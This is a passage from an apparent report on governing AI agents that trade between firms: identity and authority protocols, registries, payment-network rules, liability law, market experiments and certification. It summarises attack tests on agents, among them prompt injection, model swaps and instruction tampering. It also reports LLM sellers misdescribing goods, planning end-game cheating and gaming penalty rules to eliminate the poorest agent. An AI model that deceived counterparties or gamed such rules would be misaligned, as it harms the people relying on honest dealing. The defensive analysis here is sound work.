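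A firm's best choice in this model does not depend on what other firms do. Nagaraj and Lee infer that firms have no better stable outcome to coordinate on, and that only cutting the links between firms or mandating prevention would close the gap. The first inference depends on the assumption that risks add up. The coordination problem in the two-firm model also disappeared once losses added up.

Making firms pay for the harm they pass on, for example through liability, would also close the gap in this model, so the claim that only those two remedies would work is too strong. The model also assumes that firms cannot pay each other, sign contracts or refuse to deal, and it leaves out reputation.

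### When firms can correct the shortfall themselves

Firms that expect to deal with each other again can punish carelessness. In the two-firm case where protection costs $350, suppose each firm protects until it discovers that the other has not, then stops protecting for good. A firm that skips protection saves $50 now but pays $90 more in every later round. If its partner always finds out at once, the firm gains nothing by skipping protection as long as the chance of another round is at least 36%.

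But a firm may learn of its partner's carelessness only when its own list leaks. With q = 0.2, that happens in one careless round out of five, and the chance of another round must then be at least 74%. If A could trace only one in ten of those leaks to B, that chance would have to be about 97%. Repeated dealing therefore works best between regular partners whose failures show up quickly, such as short deliveries, and does much less to prevent leaks that nobody can trace.

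Reputation can lead partners that the firm has not yet met to punish it too. Reid and colleagues describe two obstacles. An agent with a bad record can come back under a new identity, and language models that summarise other agents' reports give too much weight to praise. On Moltbook, researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, which suggests that new identities can be easy to create. As of August 2026, no reputation system in use had overcome both obstacles. A company with a registered name and established customers can't discard its identity as easily, so reputation should work better when buyers can tie an agent to such a company.

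A could pay B for protection through their contract, offering an extra $100 a deal for the controls that cost B $60, with a penalty if B fails to maintain them. This works if A can check that the controls are in place, perhaps through logs or a spending limit that the payment system enforces. A promise to "review large orders carefully" would be much harder to check.

Contracts between direct partners also leave out firms further along the chain. In Nagaraj and Lee's 200-firm network, a firm's effect on others averaged 2.47, of which only 0.72 came from direct links. A firm that considered only its direct partners would therefore ignore about 70% of its effect. It could require those partners to impose the same terms on their own suppliers, but it would then depend on them to enforce the terms.

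Large firms can sometimes lead all the others to protect by protecting first. Heal and Kunreuther (2007), in *Modeling Interdependent Risks*, studied the smallest group of firms whose protection would have this effect, and showed that persuading this group is also the cheapest way to get every firm to protect. This group can be large. Suppose ten equal firms have all shared their lists with each other, with p, q and L as before, and protection costs $200. A firm will protect only if at most one other firm is unprotected, so eight firms would have to protect first.

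One firm's decision to protect can lead the others to protect if most of the danger comes from that firm. Suppose a large buyer deals with nine suppliers. If the buyer is unprotected, its agent leaks each supplier's list with probability 0.3, while an unprotected supplier leaks another supplier's list with probability 0.01. Whatever the other suppliers do, protection is worth at most $210 to a supplier if the buyer is unprotected and at least $277 if the buyer is protected. If protection costs $250, every supplier will therefore protect if the buyer does, and none will otherwise.

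Leading by example fails if protection costs more than $300, because a supplier then prefers to go without it even when everyone else protects. The buyer can still refuse to deal with unprotected suppliers. This works if the buyer's business is worth more to them than protection costs, and if the buyer can check that they comply. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an industry association could organise the same kind of refusal, which might help smaller firms with little power alone. However, a large buyer would have most reason to demand controls that protect itself, and its suppliers might be unable to demand the same of the buyer's agent, even if that agent was the main danger to them.

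## Shared identity, authority and records between firms' agents

A large buyer can refuse to deal with careless suppliers only if it can tell which firm is behind each agent. It also needs to know what the agent is authorized to do, whether that authority still holds, and what the two agents said and did. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) lists similar needs for financial markets and adds the need to know whether the other side delivered the service.

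Agents can pass this information to each other only in formats that both firms' systems understand. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents find each other, exchange messages and track a task. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that both protocols define how the parties communicate but not whether they can trust each other. Firms have to add their own way of establishing trust.

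### The bearings deal, step by step

**Discovery.** Suppose A's agent has never dealt with B. Under A2A, B publishes an Agent Card, a file that describes what its agent can do and how to reach it. B writes the card itself, so if B states on the card that a person reviews every large order, A has only B's word for it. A signature could show that B published the card and that nobody has altered it since, but not that a person reviews the orders. MCP doesn't help A verify B's claims either. B's agent might use MCP to query B's stock database, but A sees only the figure that B's agent reports.

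**Identity.** Next, A's agent checks that it is dealing with B. B's agent signs its messages with a private key, a secret number, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. A certificate from an authority that A accepts links that public key to B.

People often let agents use their personal logins. The US standards agency NIST describes this practice in *Back to the Future* (2026), noting that it makes it hard to tell whether the person or the agent acted. Fixed access keys for software are also risky, because anyone who copies one can use it. NIST recommends short-lived credentials, and methods that make an agent prove it holds a private key each time it presents a credential, so that a thief who copied only the credential could not use it.

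**Authority.** B's agent also needs to check whether A's agent is allowed to place the order. OAuth 2.0, an established standard for giving software limited access, lets a firm issue a token that specifies what the holder may do and when that permission expires. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows more detailed terms, which could include a spending limit.

A should not show B its full $15,000 limit, however, because some buyers' agents in Zhu and colleagues' experiment overpaid after revealing their budgets. A could instead wait until the agents agree on a price, then issue a token that covers only that order of 400 bearings for $4,000. B would learn that A had authorised the order, but not how much more A could have spent.

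Authority is harder to check when agents pass work on. Suppose A lets B's agent book a carrier at A's expense for up to $300, and B's agent gives the job to a freight broker's agent. The carrier sees a request from the broker, but needs to know that A agreed to pay up to $300. NHIMG's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance* points out that OAuth's existing methods for acting on another's behalf do not fully cover such chains.

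Each agent in the chain should be able to pass on all or part of the authority it received, but no more. B's agent could give the broker a limit of $250, but not $350. According to NIST, developers of the Transaction Tokens specification are working on ways to carry such limits down a chain. The Decentralized Identity Foundation says one request may need permissions from several sources. The carrier, for example, might need A's permission to charge its account and a warehouse's permission to collect the goods.

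A2A can carry the offers, but the agents still have to define terms such as "deadline". Both then sign the same final text. If B later claims that the order was for 300 bearings, A can show B's signature on an order for 400. The signature does not prove that B has 400 bearings. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar limit for software that fetches data, which can prove that a weather report came from a particular website but not that the report is correct.

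**Revocation.** A may withdraw its agent's authority after issuing the token. If tokens last ten minutes, B could rely on withdrawn authority for up to ten minutes, or five on average if withdrawals come at random moments. B could shorten this gap by checking with A's server that the token is still valid just before it commits. If the server doesn't respond, a strict seller would wait, but a lax one might confirm the order anyway, so the firms should agree in advance who bears the loss when this happens. B should also have ordinary software make the check rather than its agent, since some agents in Santos-Grueiro's tests had a tool for checking their authority but did not use it.

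### Joining the firms' records

Even accurate records may not show who caused a loss. Suppose A orders bearings of grade P5 and receives the less precise grade P6. A's log shows an order to B for P5. B bought the bearings from a supplier, C, whose log shows an order from B for P6. But B placed dozens of orders that day, and nothing in C's log connects this one to A's. B can claim that a different order it sent to C was the one for A's bearings, and neither A nor C can disprove it.

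The firms could repair this broken chain by putting the same reference number on every message about A's order, including B's order to C, and having every agent sign what it sends. Their logs could then be joined. A would have B's signed acceptance of an order for P5, and C would have B's signed order for P6 with the same number. Together, these records would show that the grade changed at B.

This would work even if B logged only completed orders, because its trading partners would hold the messages it signed. It would fail if B left out the reference number, so C's agent would have to reject orders without one. B might also object to revealing its suppliers to A. The reference number could be random so that it identifies no one, and the firms could agree that B must name its supplier only in a dispute.

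Joinable logs could also encourage firms to protect each other's data, even if the logs are never used in court. A firm's threat to stop cooperating keeps a partner careful only if the firm can trace leaks to that partner, and signed records would make more leaks traceable. Logs would help most when data leaks through an agent's recorded messages, and less when someone copies it by another route.

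### A full design: Agent Trust Infrastructure

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, combine identity, authority and records in one system. Each organisation runs its own certificate authority, which can vouch only for that organisation's agents. Two organisations that want to deal with each other exchange their authorities' public keys, so they do not need a common authority above them. Software outside the language model then applies five layers of control:

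1. **Identity:** The request must carry a valid signature from the sender's key.
2. **Trust:** A partner's authority must have issued a certificate for that key. The certificate must be in date, and the receiver must not have revoked the agent or its organisation.
3. **Attestation:** The agent's model, tools and instructions must match the approved versions.
4. **Policy:** Fixed rules apply each time the agent uses a tool. One rule lets an outside organisation read certain records but not change them.
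5. **Accountability:** Each allowed action goes into a signed log.

Each log entry includes a hash of the previous one, a short code that changes if anyone alters that entry, so changing an entry or deleting one from the middle breaks the chain. In a short test, the software caught every kind of alteration that Nguyen and Husain tried, but it could not detect entries deleted from the end. Someone with the organisation's signing key could also write a new log. A trading partner could guard against both by saving the latest hash with each order, since it would then notice if the earlier entries no longer matched.

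The log does not yet record who passed a task to whom, which the firms in the bearings example would need to know. The simulated organisations also shared one log, so the tests did not show whether separate firms could combine their records.

Nguyen and Husain simulated eight organisations with university-style offices, such as admissions and financial aid, and used two of them for the attack tests. They tried 14 attacks on five models, with five wordings of each attack and three repetitions. A panel of language models judged whether each attack had failed. The table shows some of the results.

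| Attack | Stopped without ATI | Stopped with all checks |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider without credentials requests private data | 20% | 100% |
| Someone replaces the agent's model | 0% | 100% |
| Someone changes the agent's instructions | 27% | 100% |
| Compromised partner sends harmful content | 37% | 100% |
| Sender resubmits a completed transaction | 15% | 75% |
| Outside organisation requests a change to records | 15% | 71% |
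| Prompt injection | 51% | 52% |
| Agent combines private data from two offices | 31% | 32% |
| All 14 attacks | 43% | 84% |

The researchers inferred some of the values in the overall figures from how the checks work. For the 11 attacks they measured throughout, the share stopped rose from 40% to 80%. The result for the compromised partner also assumes that the other organisation already knew to revoke it.

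The overall improvement depends heavily on the mix of attacks. If nine out of ten attacks on a firm were prompt injections and the rest came from outsiders without credentials, the share stopped would rise only from about 48% to 57%. Resistance to prompt injection still varied by model, with two models never stopping it and another stopping it 93% of the time. The five models included older ones such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so newer models might do better even without ATI.

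The checks barely slowed or disrupted ordinary work. Agents completed 91% of harmless tasks without ATI and 92% with it, and the checks for one request took about 174 microseconds. A firm's main costs would probably come from managing keys, approved versions and revocations.

The attestation results warrant more caution because, in the simulation, each organisation checked its own agent. Nguyen and Husain also released software that lets the receiver check the sender's agent, but the results in the table do not come from it. The software relies on a report from the sender's own computer, which could be false if an attacker controlled that computer. The receiver would therefore still have to take part of the claim on trust.

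### Open registries and the ERC-8004 standard

ATI suits organisations that know each other well enough to exchange keys. Others could look each other up in a public registry. ERC-8004 is a standard for such registries on Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are shared databases that no single firm controls. Since 29 January 2026, anyone has been able to register an agent and link it to a description. A second registry holds ratings, and a third is meant to hold independent checks of agents' work. Xiong and colleagues found no working version of the third on the three blockchains they studied.

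Registrations have grown quickly. An updated version of *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) counts 530,266 by 1 September 2026, made by 321,100 addresses. But it cautions that an entry means little if it costs little to create.

Most entries appear to be placeholders. Xiong and colleagues examined 173,473 registrations up to 13 May 2026. On Ethereum, 3% had a valid description that listed at least one service, compared with 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a description.

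*From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (Mafrur and Khusumanegara, 2026) looked more closely at the first 10,000 agents registered on Ethereum. Only 67 listed a service, 628 had a rating, and 19 had a description, a service, a rating and a registration on another blockchain. One reviewer supplied 66% of the ratings. The data came from *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026), which shows that all 10,000 agents were registered within eight hours on launch day. They are therefore a poor sample of later use, but Xiong and colleagues found much the same pattern over more than three months.

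The ratings are also easy to fake. Reviewers can rate agents they have never dealt with, and owners, who cannot rate their own agents directly, can do so from another address. The median cost of faking or ruining a reputation was about 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on BNB Smart Chain and Base. Xiong and colleagues flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as part of coordinated groups of fake accounts. Removing the flagged reviewers' ratings would leave 87% of the rated agents on Base with none.

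Even honest ratings are hard to combine because some reviewers score out of 5, others score out of 100, and some record an agent's revenue in dollars. One extreme rating can also distort a simple average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, but the registry would accept a single rating of about −155,000, which would bring that average down to zero.

An owner can transfer a registration, so it might sell an agent's identity along with its good record. Anyone who then relied on that record would be judging the new owner by the previous owner's conduct.

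These studies cover the first months of one standard and do not measure the business that agents conduct elsewhere. The researchers also could not observe what agents do off the blockchain, where most of their actual work takes place. Even so, A would learn very little about B from an ERC-8004 entry alone. A could recognise the same registered agent again, but the entry would not show which company was responsible for it.

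### NIST's work and the risk of incompatible standards

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. It supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols and research on agents' security and identity. According to Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, it is likely to produce voluntary guidelines. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), part of a related project, NIST asked how organisations should identify agents and which existing standards they could adapt. The project also covers issuing, updating and revoking agents' credentials, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*.

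In October 2026, after receiving more than 600 responses, NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and the agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions. Organisations should also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. B's spending limit lacks this separation because it exists only as a sentence in the agent's instructions.

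NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. It plans to publish a practice guide with example systems. Customers' agents are particularly difficult because a company has little control over their identities.

Forkast's *What is agent identity* (2026) reports that agent identity had no single ratified standard by mid-2026, although several efforts were under way. NIST warned that without confidence in agents and ways for them to work together, innovators could face "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption".

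Incompatible standards could also cause losses. Suppose A's system treats a token with no stated spending limit as authorizing no spending, while B's treats it as authorizing unlimited spending. A service that translates between the two formats then accidentally drops the limit from a customer's token. Although both systems would be following their own standards correctly, A's would reject an order that came with this token, and B's would accept an order of any size.

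A single standard for the format and meaning of each field would avoid this mismatch. Firms could still check tokens with different software, so a flaw in one program would not expose them all.

### A known firm with unknown controls

Even a complete identity system would let some familiar attacks through. In the earlier catalogue example, the message with the false bank details would carry B's genuine signature and a valid certificate. B's agent would still be running the model, tools and instructions that B had approved, so the attestation would match too. To stop the payment, A would need its own rule, such as one that bars outside messages from changing bank details.

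B also decides what counts as approved. If B approves an agent with no filter and a spending limit that exists only in its instructions, attestation confirms only that B is running that agent. A would need an independent audit to learn whether the approved controls were adequate.

Weak controls can make an agent's identity unreliable. NIST notes that organisations often leave access keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. If B left its agent's private key there, a thief could sign orders as B until someone noticed and revoked the key. ATI cannot detect a stolen key on its own. A certificate is therefore stronger evidence of identity when the firm guards its keys well, though certificates from careful and careless firms may look the same.

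Common protocols may also lead firms to connect their agents to more counterparties. Wibowo and Polyzos (2025), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, argue that each capability or interface added to an agent gives attackers another way in. In the earlier outbreak model, with 20% of agents lax, raising contacts from 6 to 9 would raise the average number of new cases per compromised agent from 0.72 to 1.08, so an outbreak could grow. Identity checks alone would not prevent this, since the harmful messages would come from genuine agents.

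Shared identity could still help firms stop an outbreak by showing them which agent to block. If the other firms blocked each compromised agent after it had contacted half of its 9 partners, the average would fall to 0.54. But someone would have to notice the problem in time, and a lax firm that logs only completed orders may be the last to find out that its agent is compromised.

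## Rules set by marketplaces and payment networks

A can confirm that it is dealing with B and still know nothing about B's controls. A marketplace or payment network can address this problem by refusing to admit B's agent until B adopts certain controls. It does not need to own B or have legal authority over it, as long as B wants the customers or payments it would otherwise lose.

In the earlier example where protection cost $350, each firm saved $50 a round by going without it. Suppose a marketplace requires protection, detects one violation in ten and expels violators. A firm then does better by complying if losing access would cost it more than $500. A supplier that gets most of its orders through the marketplace would lose far more than that, but one that sells there twice a year might take the risk.

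Rules can also apply through a chain of contracts. Visa publishes rules for the banks and other financial institutions in its system. A shop that takes Visa cards has a separate agreement with its acquirer, the institution that handles its card payments, and that agreement can impose further requirements. Visa can therefore influence how a shop behaves without owning or directly supervising it.

### Eight tools and the failures they address

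The examples in this table are invented, but most of the tools appear in Reid and colleagues' recommendations for federated governance.

| Tool | Example | Failure it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission conditions | Software must enforce each agent's spending limit | Firms without basic controls | Controls may lapse after admission |
| Message formats | Every order states when the goods reach the buyer | Missing or ambiguous terms | Firms may still read a field differently |
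| Transaction limits | An agent can commit $50,000 a day | One faulty agent causing a huge loss | Many agents can fail within their limits |
| Waiting periods | New bank details take effect after a day | Errors and fraud that a person could catch | Honest firms wait too |
| Incident reporting | Firms report a compromised agent within an hour | Contagion | Someone has to notice first |
| Circuit breakers | Trading pauses if orders for a product jump tenfold | Common failure and runaway reactions | Sound orders stop as well |
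| Dispute procedures | An arbitrator can order a refund | Losses discovered after a deal | People decide slowly |
| Expulsion | A firm loses access after repeated violations | Persistent carelessness or dishonesty | The firm may return under a new name |

Some of these tools work because the marketplace can see deals that a single buyer can't. If B's agent promised the same 400 bearings twice, a marketplace that had reserved the stock for the first order could block the second.

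A transaction limit of $50,000 a day caps what one faulty agent can commit. But if a bad model update made 200 agents over-order at once, they could commit $10 million in a day without any of them exceeding its limit. Only a circuit breaker triggered by their combined total would stop them. Reid and colleagues recommend slowing the agents down first and pausing the whole system only if that fails. They also advise keeping the trigger levels secret so that agents can't learn to stay just below them.

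Waiting periods make much more sense for rare, dangerous actions than for routine ones. Suppose one in 1,000 changes to bank details is fraudulent, each fraud would divert $40,000, and a day's wait lets firms catch three quarters of the frauds. The wait then saves an average of $30 per change. If the same share of ordinary $4,000 orders were bad and firms caught the same fraction of them, a day's wait would save only $3 per order, which is probably less than the delay costs.

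Reid and colleagues suggest borrowing taint tracing for incident reports. Software tags each piece of data with its origin and keeps the tag as agents pass the data on. If B reported a poisoned catalogue, the marketplace could find every agent that had received data derived from it, provided the firms' systems had preserved the tags.

Dispute rules should specify who arbitrates, what counts as evidence and how long a firm has to cancel. A common cancellation period would fix the mismatch described earlier between B's 24-hour window and A's two-day review.

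### What Visa and Mastercard require

Visa released a framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026, according to Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti's *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (2026). Visa's documentation for developers shows how a company that offers shopping agents gets access:

1. The company identifies itself and registers with Visa, which can then check its agent's signatures when the agent asks for payment details.
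2. It tests its system with dummy data in two stages, and needs Visa's approval to move to each next stage and to real payments.
3. When a customer adds a card, Visa issues a token that stands in for the card number. The company keeps the token and not the number.
4. The customer proves their identity if necessary, for example with a one-time code, and sets up a passkey, a login credential tied to their device.
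5. The customer uses the passkey to consent to a purchase instruction.

If the passkey setup fails, the company can't create a purchase instruction for that customer unless Visa has approved an exception. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an alert from the US law firm Goodwin, adds that Visa requires the company to enforce limits that match what the customer delegated and to keep detailed records of each transaction. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes a cryptographic way for merchants to tell a Visa-approved agent from a malicious bot.

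Mastercard launched Agent Pay for Machines in June 2026. The system gives every agent a credential, lets organisations set spending limits that software enforces, and guarantees settlement. Mastercard has also released Verifiable Intent, an open specification for proving what the user asked for. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* reports that the specification works with Google's Agent Payments Protocol and that Google, IBM and Fiserv have committed to it.

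These systems would stop B's agent from exceeding its spending limit, but B would still choose the limit and could set it at $1 million.

The checks also wouldn't stop a false product description from misleading a genuine agent. Visa leaves some security details out of its public rules, so a trading partner can't read the complete minimum standard.

### Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing

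Suppose a man gives an agent his payment details and asks it to buy a garden pump for about $300, but sets no firm limit. The agent decides that an $800 pump is better value and buys it, and the seller ships it in good faith. Under US law, who bears the loss depends partly on how he paid.

If the money came from his bank account, Regulation E applies. Goodwin explains that the law presumes a payment is authorised when a consumer has given an agent payment credentials, even if the agent goes beyond what the consumer intended. The bank would owe him nothing unless he had already told it that the agent no longer had permission, or the bank had breached its own security procedures. He could still make a claim against the company that provided the agent.

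If he used a credit card, Regulation Z applies. A payment counts as authorised if the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority arguably covers an agent that seemed to have permission but exceeded it. He can still dispute a charge for goods that he did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. An unwanted pump that arrived exactly as described fits neither ground well, but Goodwin expects some customers who regret a purchase to dispute it on these grounds. If the card issuer credits his account after investigating, the seller bears the loss in practice.

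If a firm made the same purchase by wire transfer, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code would apply. A bank and its customer can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. The firm would therefore have to try to recover its money from the seller or the agent's provider. Regulation E and the dispute rights in Regulation Z protect consumers, so they would offer A little protection when it buys bearings from B.

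In credit card payments, a seller with strict controls can lose money because controls on the buyer's side are weak. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) points out that in a chargeback, where the card issuer reverses the payment, the merchant ultimately bears the loss unless it can prove proper authorisation. The buyer's agent provider may hold that proof. Large merchants can shift the risk to the provider by contract, but Goodwin doubts that small ones have the bargaining power. A merchant with too many chargebacks can also face penalties or lose its payment processing.

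An article on Mondaq calls purchases like the pump "misauthorized", meaning that the agent and the credentials were genuine but the result was not what the user meant. The user, the seller, the payment company and the agent's provider may each hold only part of the record, so the outcome can depend on who has evidence for their account. The networks' requirements for instructions and records should help most in these disputes. But Goodwin notes that following network rules will probably protect a provider from the network's fines but not from a customer's claim that its agent exceeded its authority.

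### Experiments that change the rules

Three experiments from 2026 tested how agents respond to different market rules. Lei and colleagues compared ratings alone with ratings plus an optional deposit. Their GPT-4o sellers misdescribed their goods when ratings were the only check.

A seller earned $4 on a high-quality item described honestly, $1 on a low-quality item described honestly, and $6 on a low-quality item sold as high-quality. The deposit on a high-quality claim was $8, and a buyer could challenge the claim for $1. If buyers challenge a false claim with probability p, a seller who lies expects to earn 6 − 8p dollars. Lying therefore earns less than honestly selling a high-quality item when p exceeds 25%.

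Across five runs of each version, the deposit cut the average number of fraudulent sales from 45.8 to 14.0. Sellers' total profit rose from $1,234 to $1,625, buyers' benefit almost doubled, and transactions rose from 357 to 462. With ratings alone, every seller planned to cheat near the end, when a bad rating could no longer hurt it.

The deposit was less reliable when sellers were under financial pressure. Lei and colleagues sent sellers messages about a price war, although the platform still fixed the prices. Fraudulent sales averaged 8.0 with the deposit and 9.8 without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. Under two other kinds of financial pressure, the deposit almost eliminated fraud.

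Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, compared more kinds of rules. Eighteen agents running DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and had to barter for the other two. An agent could accept a trade, reject it, or take the other side's goods and deliver nothing. Over the 200 rounds, Ng and Shen added programs that always cheated. These made up 16 of the 34 traders in the last 50 rounds. The table shows the honest agents' average total benefit in simulation points.

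| Rule added to free communication | Benefit |
|---|---|
| A neutral mediator carries out the trade if both sides agree to use it | 1,556 |
| Agents can cut links with cheats and seek new partners | 1,352 |
| A regulator warns, fines and then suspends cheats | 1,288 |
| No added rule | 1,209 |
| Agents can sign contracts with a penalty for breach | 1,130 |
| Everyone sees a reputation score | 1,105 |
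| Victims can pay a fee to file a complaint | 852 |
| Agents can pay to punish others | 685 |

The regulator is most like a payment network. It acted, for example, when an agent cheated in more than 40% of its recent trades, and a suspended agent could not trade for three rounds. The regulator raised the honest agents' benefit by about 7% over no added rule, compared with 29% for the mediator. A mediator can work without information about either side's controls, because neither side can keep the other's goods without delivering its own. It would help less with hidden defects, which this simulation did not include.

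Each rule had only one run, so the smaller differences may be chance. Ng and Shen later attacked the mediated market with six versions of a hostile agent. The most effective version cut the honest agents' benefit by 13%, but the first version raised it by 14%. Ng and Shen suggest that the clumsy attackers provided useful extra trade. Results may instead vary this much from run to run, in which case even the mediator's lead over the second-placed rule is uncertain.

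Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, tested rules for who should suffer when a group fails. Three agents had 12 units of resources between them and had to contribute enough to reach a shared target within three rounds. Four rules eliminated one agent after a round that fell short: the poorest, the richest, a random one or one chosen by vote. A fifth rule eliminated all the agents at the end if the group had still failed. Chen ran 33,924 games across 228 starting positions and seven models.

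Changing only the penalty rule changed the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. No rule was safest for every model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the all-or-nothing rule eliminated no agents, while the rule that eliminated the richest led to an average loss of 58% of agents. With Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 41% and 9%. A marketplace that tested a penalty rule on one model could therefore see many more agents eliminated when its members switched to another.

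Eliminating the poorest was never clearly the safest rule for any model. Suppose three agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units and the target is 10. The two richer agents can reach the target alone, but if nobody contributes in the first round, the rule removes the poorest agent and the richer two can still contribute afterwards. Agents often exploited this. In a one-round version with GPT-5.1, the rule eliminated a poorest agent in 81% of games when the instructions said the poorest would lose, but in only 22% when they did not say who would lose, even though the payoffs were identical.

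Hiding the target was much less effective over three rounds, reducing the rate only from 87% to 65%. The agents saw who disappeared and worked out the rule. The same could happen with secret trigger levels for circuit breakers, so a marketplace that relies on secrecy would need to keep changing them.

These were simple games without communication, and the agents were usually instructed to survive and become the richest. When Chen gave GPT-5.1 a cooperative goal instead, the poorest agent still lost in 68% of three-round games. A marketplace that suspended its lowest-rated seller whenever total complaints got too high might create a similar incentive, since the other sellers could let complaints rise and only the lowest-rated one would be suspended.

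### Lost trade, borders and rivals

Strict rules can drive firms away. In Ng and Shen's market, agents completed 12,563 trades without added rules and 2,717 with penalty contracts, partly because many agents refused to sign or never replied. In Lei and colleagues' market, however, trade rose when sellers could post deposits. The deposit was cheap for an honest seller, and buyers could see it. The penalty contracts added several steps and exposed even honest agents to a possible penalty. A marketplace is more likely to keep its members if its rules place little burden on careful firms and help them attract customers.

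The firms that leave may also be those with the laxest controls. Their departure would make the marketplace safer for the firms that remain, but in the earlier outbreak model, lax agents that traded only among themselves had far larger outbreaks.

A network's rules also cover only part of a transaction. Visa can check that A's agent had permission to pay B, but that check doesn't control how B's agent chooses suppliers on the open web. Other networks write their own rules. American Banker's *Visa expands agentic commerce; Revolut battles Italian regulators* reports that China's UnionPay has released a protocol for registering agents and authorising their payments, although UnionPay designed it to work with others.

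Connecting the networks would reduce these gaps but give more power to whoever runs the connection. In *Visa’s agentic commerce hub positions the network as an agentic middle man*, EMARKETER describes a Visa service that links businesses to several protocols and payment systems. EMARKETER expects competition to shift towards control of the gateway between them. A firm that controlled such a gateway could block dangerous agents, but it could also exclude a competitor's agent by calling it dangerous.

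Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI search company, shows how hard it can be to separate a marketplace's risk controls from its commercial interests. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an agent that can log into a customer's Amazon account and shop. Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity had disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser and had continued after Amazon told it to stop. Perplexity argued that an agent working for a customer should have the same access as the customer, and accused Amazon of protecting its advertising business.

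In March 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco ordered Perplexity to stop using its Comet agent to enter password-protected Amazon accounts. The judge found that Amazon would probably be able to show that the agent had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals put the order on hold later that month. Both decisions were preliminary, and neither settled whether a customer's permission is enough.

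Amazon has a reasonable safety argument for making agents identify themselves. A shop that believes it is dealing with a person can't apply the limits or checks it designed for agents. But Amazon also has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and sells advertising to people who browse its site, so it could gain by excluding a rival's agent even if that agent were safe. If a court lets Amazon refuse any agent it hasn't approved, Amazon could use that power to enforce a disclosure rule, but also to exclude a competitor that obeyed the rule.

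It would be easier to tell when a gatekeeper was using safety as a pretext if it published its admission conditions, applied them to its own agents and let an outside body hear appeals. If Amazon still refused an agent that identified itself and met the same security conditions as its own assistant, Rufus, safety would be a much less convincing explanation.

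## Certification and what it can show about a counterparty

A marketplace that publishes its admission conditions still has to find out which agents meet them. Asking each firm is unreliable, because a careless or dishonest one could say yes without meeting the conditions. Under certification, a third party checks, then states that an agent or its deployer met a given standard at a given time. A firm could also rely on a counterparty's certificate when the two deal outside any marketplace.

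### Declarations, certificates and live checks

Suppose B wants to convince A that software stops B's agent from committing more than $50,000 a day. B can declare this itself, pay an auditor to confirm it, or use runtime attestation, in which B's computers send signed evidence of the software and settings they are running.

| Evidence | What it shows | How long it holds | Who can rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|
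| Self-declaration | B made the claim | Until B changes its agent | Anyone who trusts B |
| Third-party certificate | An auditor found that a particular system met a standard | Until it expires or the system changes | Anyone who trusts the auditor and knows what the audit covered |
| Runtime attestation | The approved software and settings are running | Only at the moment of the check | A counterparty that can verify the signature and trusts the computer that produced it |

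An attacker who controls B's computer could make it send a false report, as with Nguyen and Husain's software. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes running agents in a protected part of the processor that signs a record of what they do. The design comes from a foundation that promotes its own blockchain for agents, and the paper's main case study is hypothetical. Even a perfect version would not show that $50,000 was a sensible limit.

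A certificate and an attestation are more useful together. The certificate could list the versions that the auditor tested, and the attestation could show that B still runs them. If B rewrote its agent's instructions after the audit, the attestation would no longer match the certificate, and A's agent could refuse the order. But when B's model runs on the developer's servers, B can attest only to its own settings, and the developer would have to supply the evidence about the model.

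A's agent also has to recognise fake certificates, since some buyers' agents in the simulated market sent more money to businesses that had made up their certificates. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe "verifiable credentials" that would automate this check. The issuer signs the credential, B's agent stores it, and A's agent verifies the signature. A still has to decide whether to trust the issuer, and its agent should check that nobody has revoked the credential.

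### Model, agent or management

A would learn very little from a certificate for B's model, because A runs the same model. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a US company that certifies and insures agents, similarly argues that assessing the model alone cannot establish whether a particular deployment has adequate controls. AIUC made this argument in *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

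An auditor could instead certify how B manages AI, including whether someone is accountable for the agent and whether staff review its risks and fix the problems they find. Such a certificate is evidence about B's future agents as well as its current one, but a firm with good procedures can still launch a bad agent.

A certificate for the deployed agent comes closest to what A needs, although its scope may be narrow. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, firms with several agents typically start by certifying the riskiest ones. If B certified its sales agent but not its stock-tracking agent, the sales agent could make A a false promise by relying on the uncertified agent.

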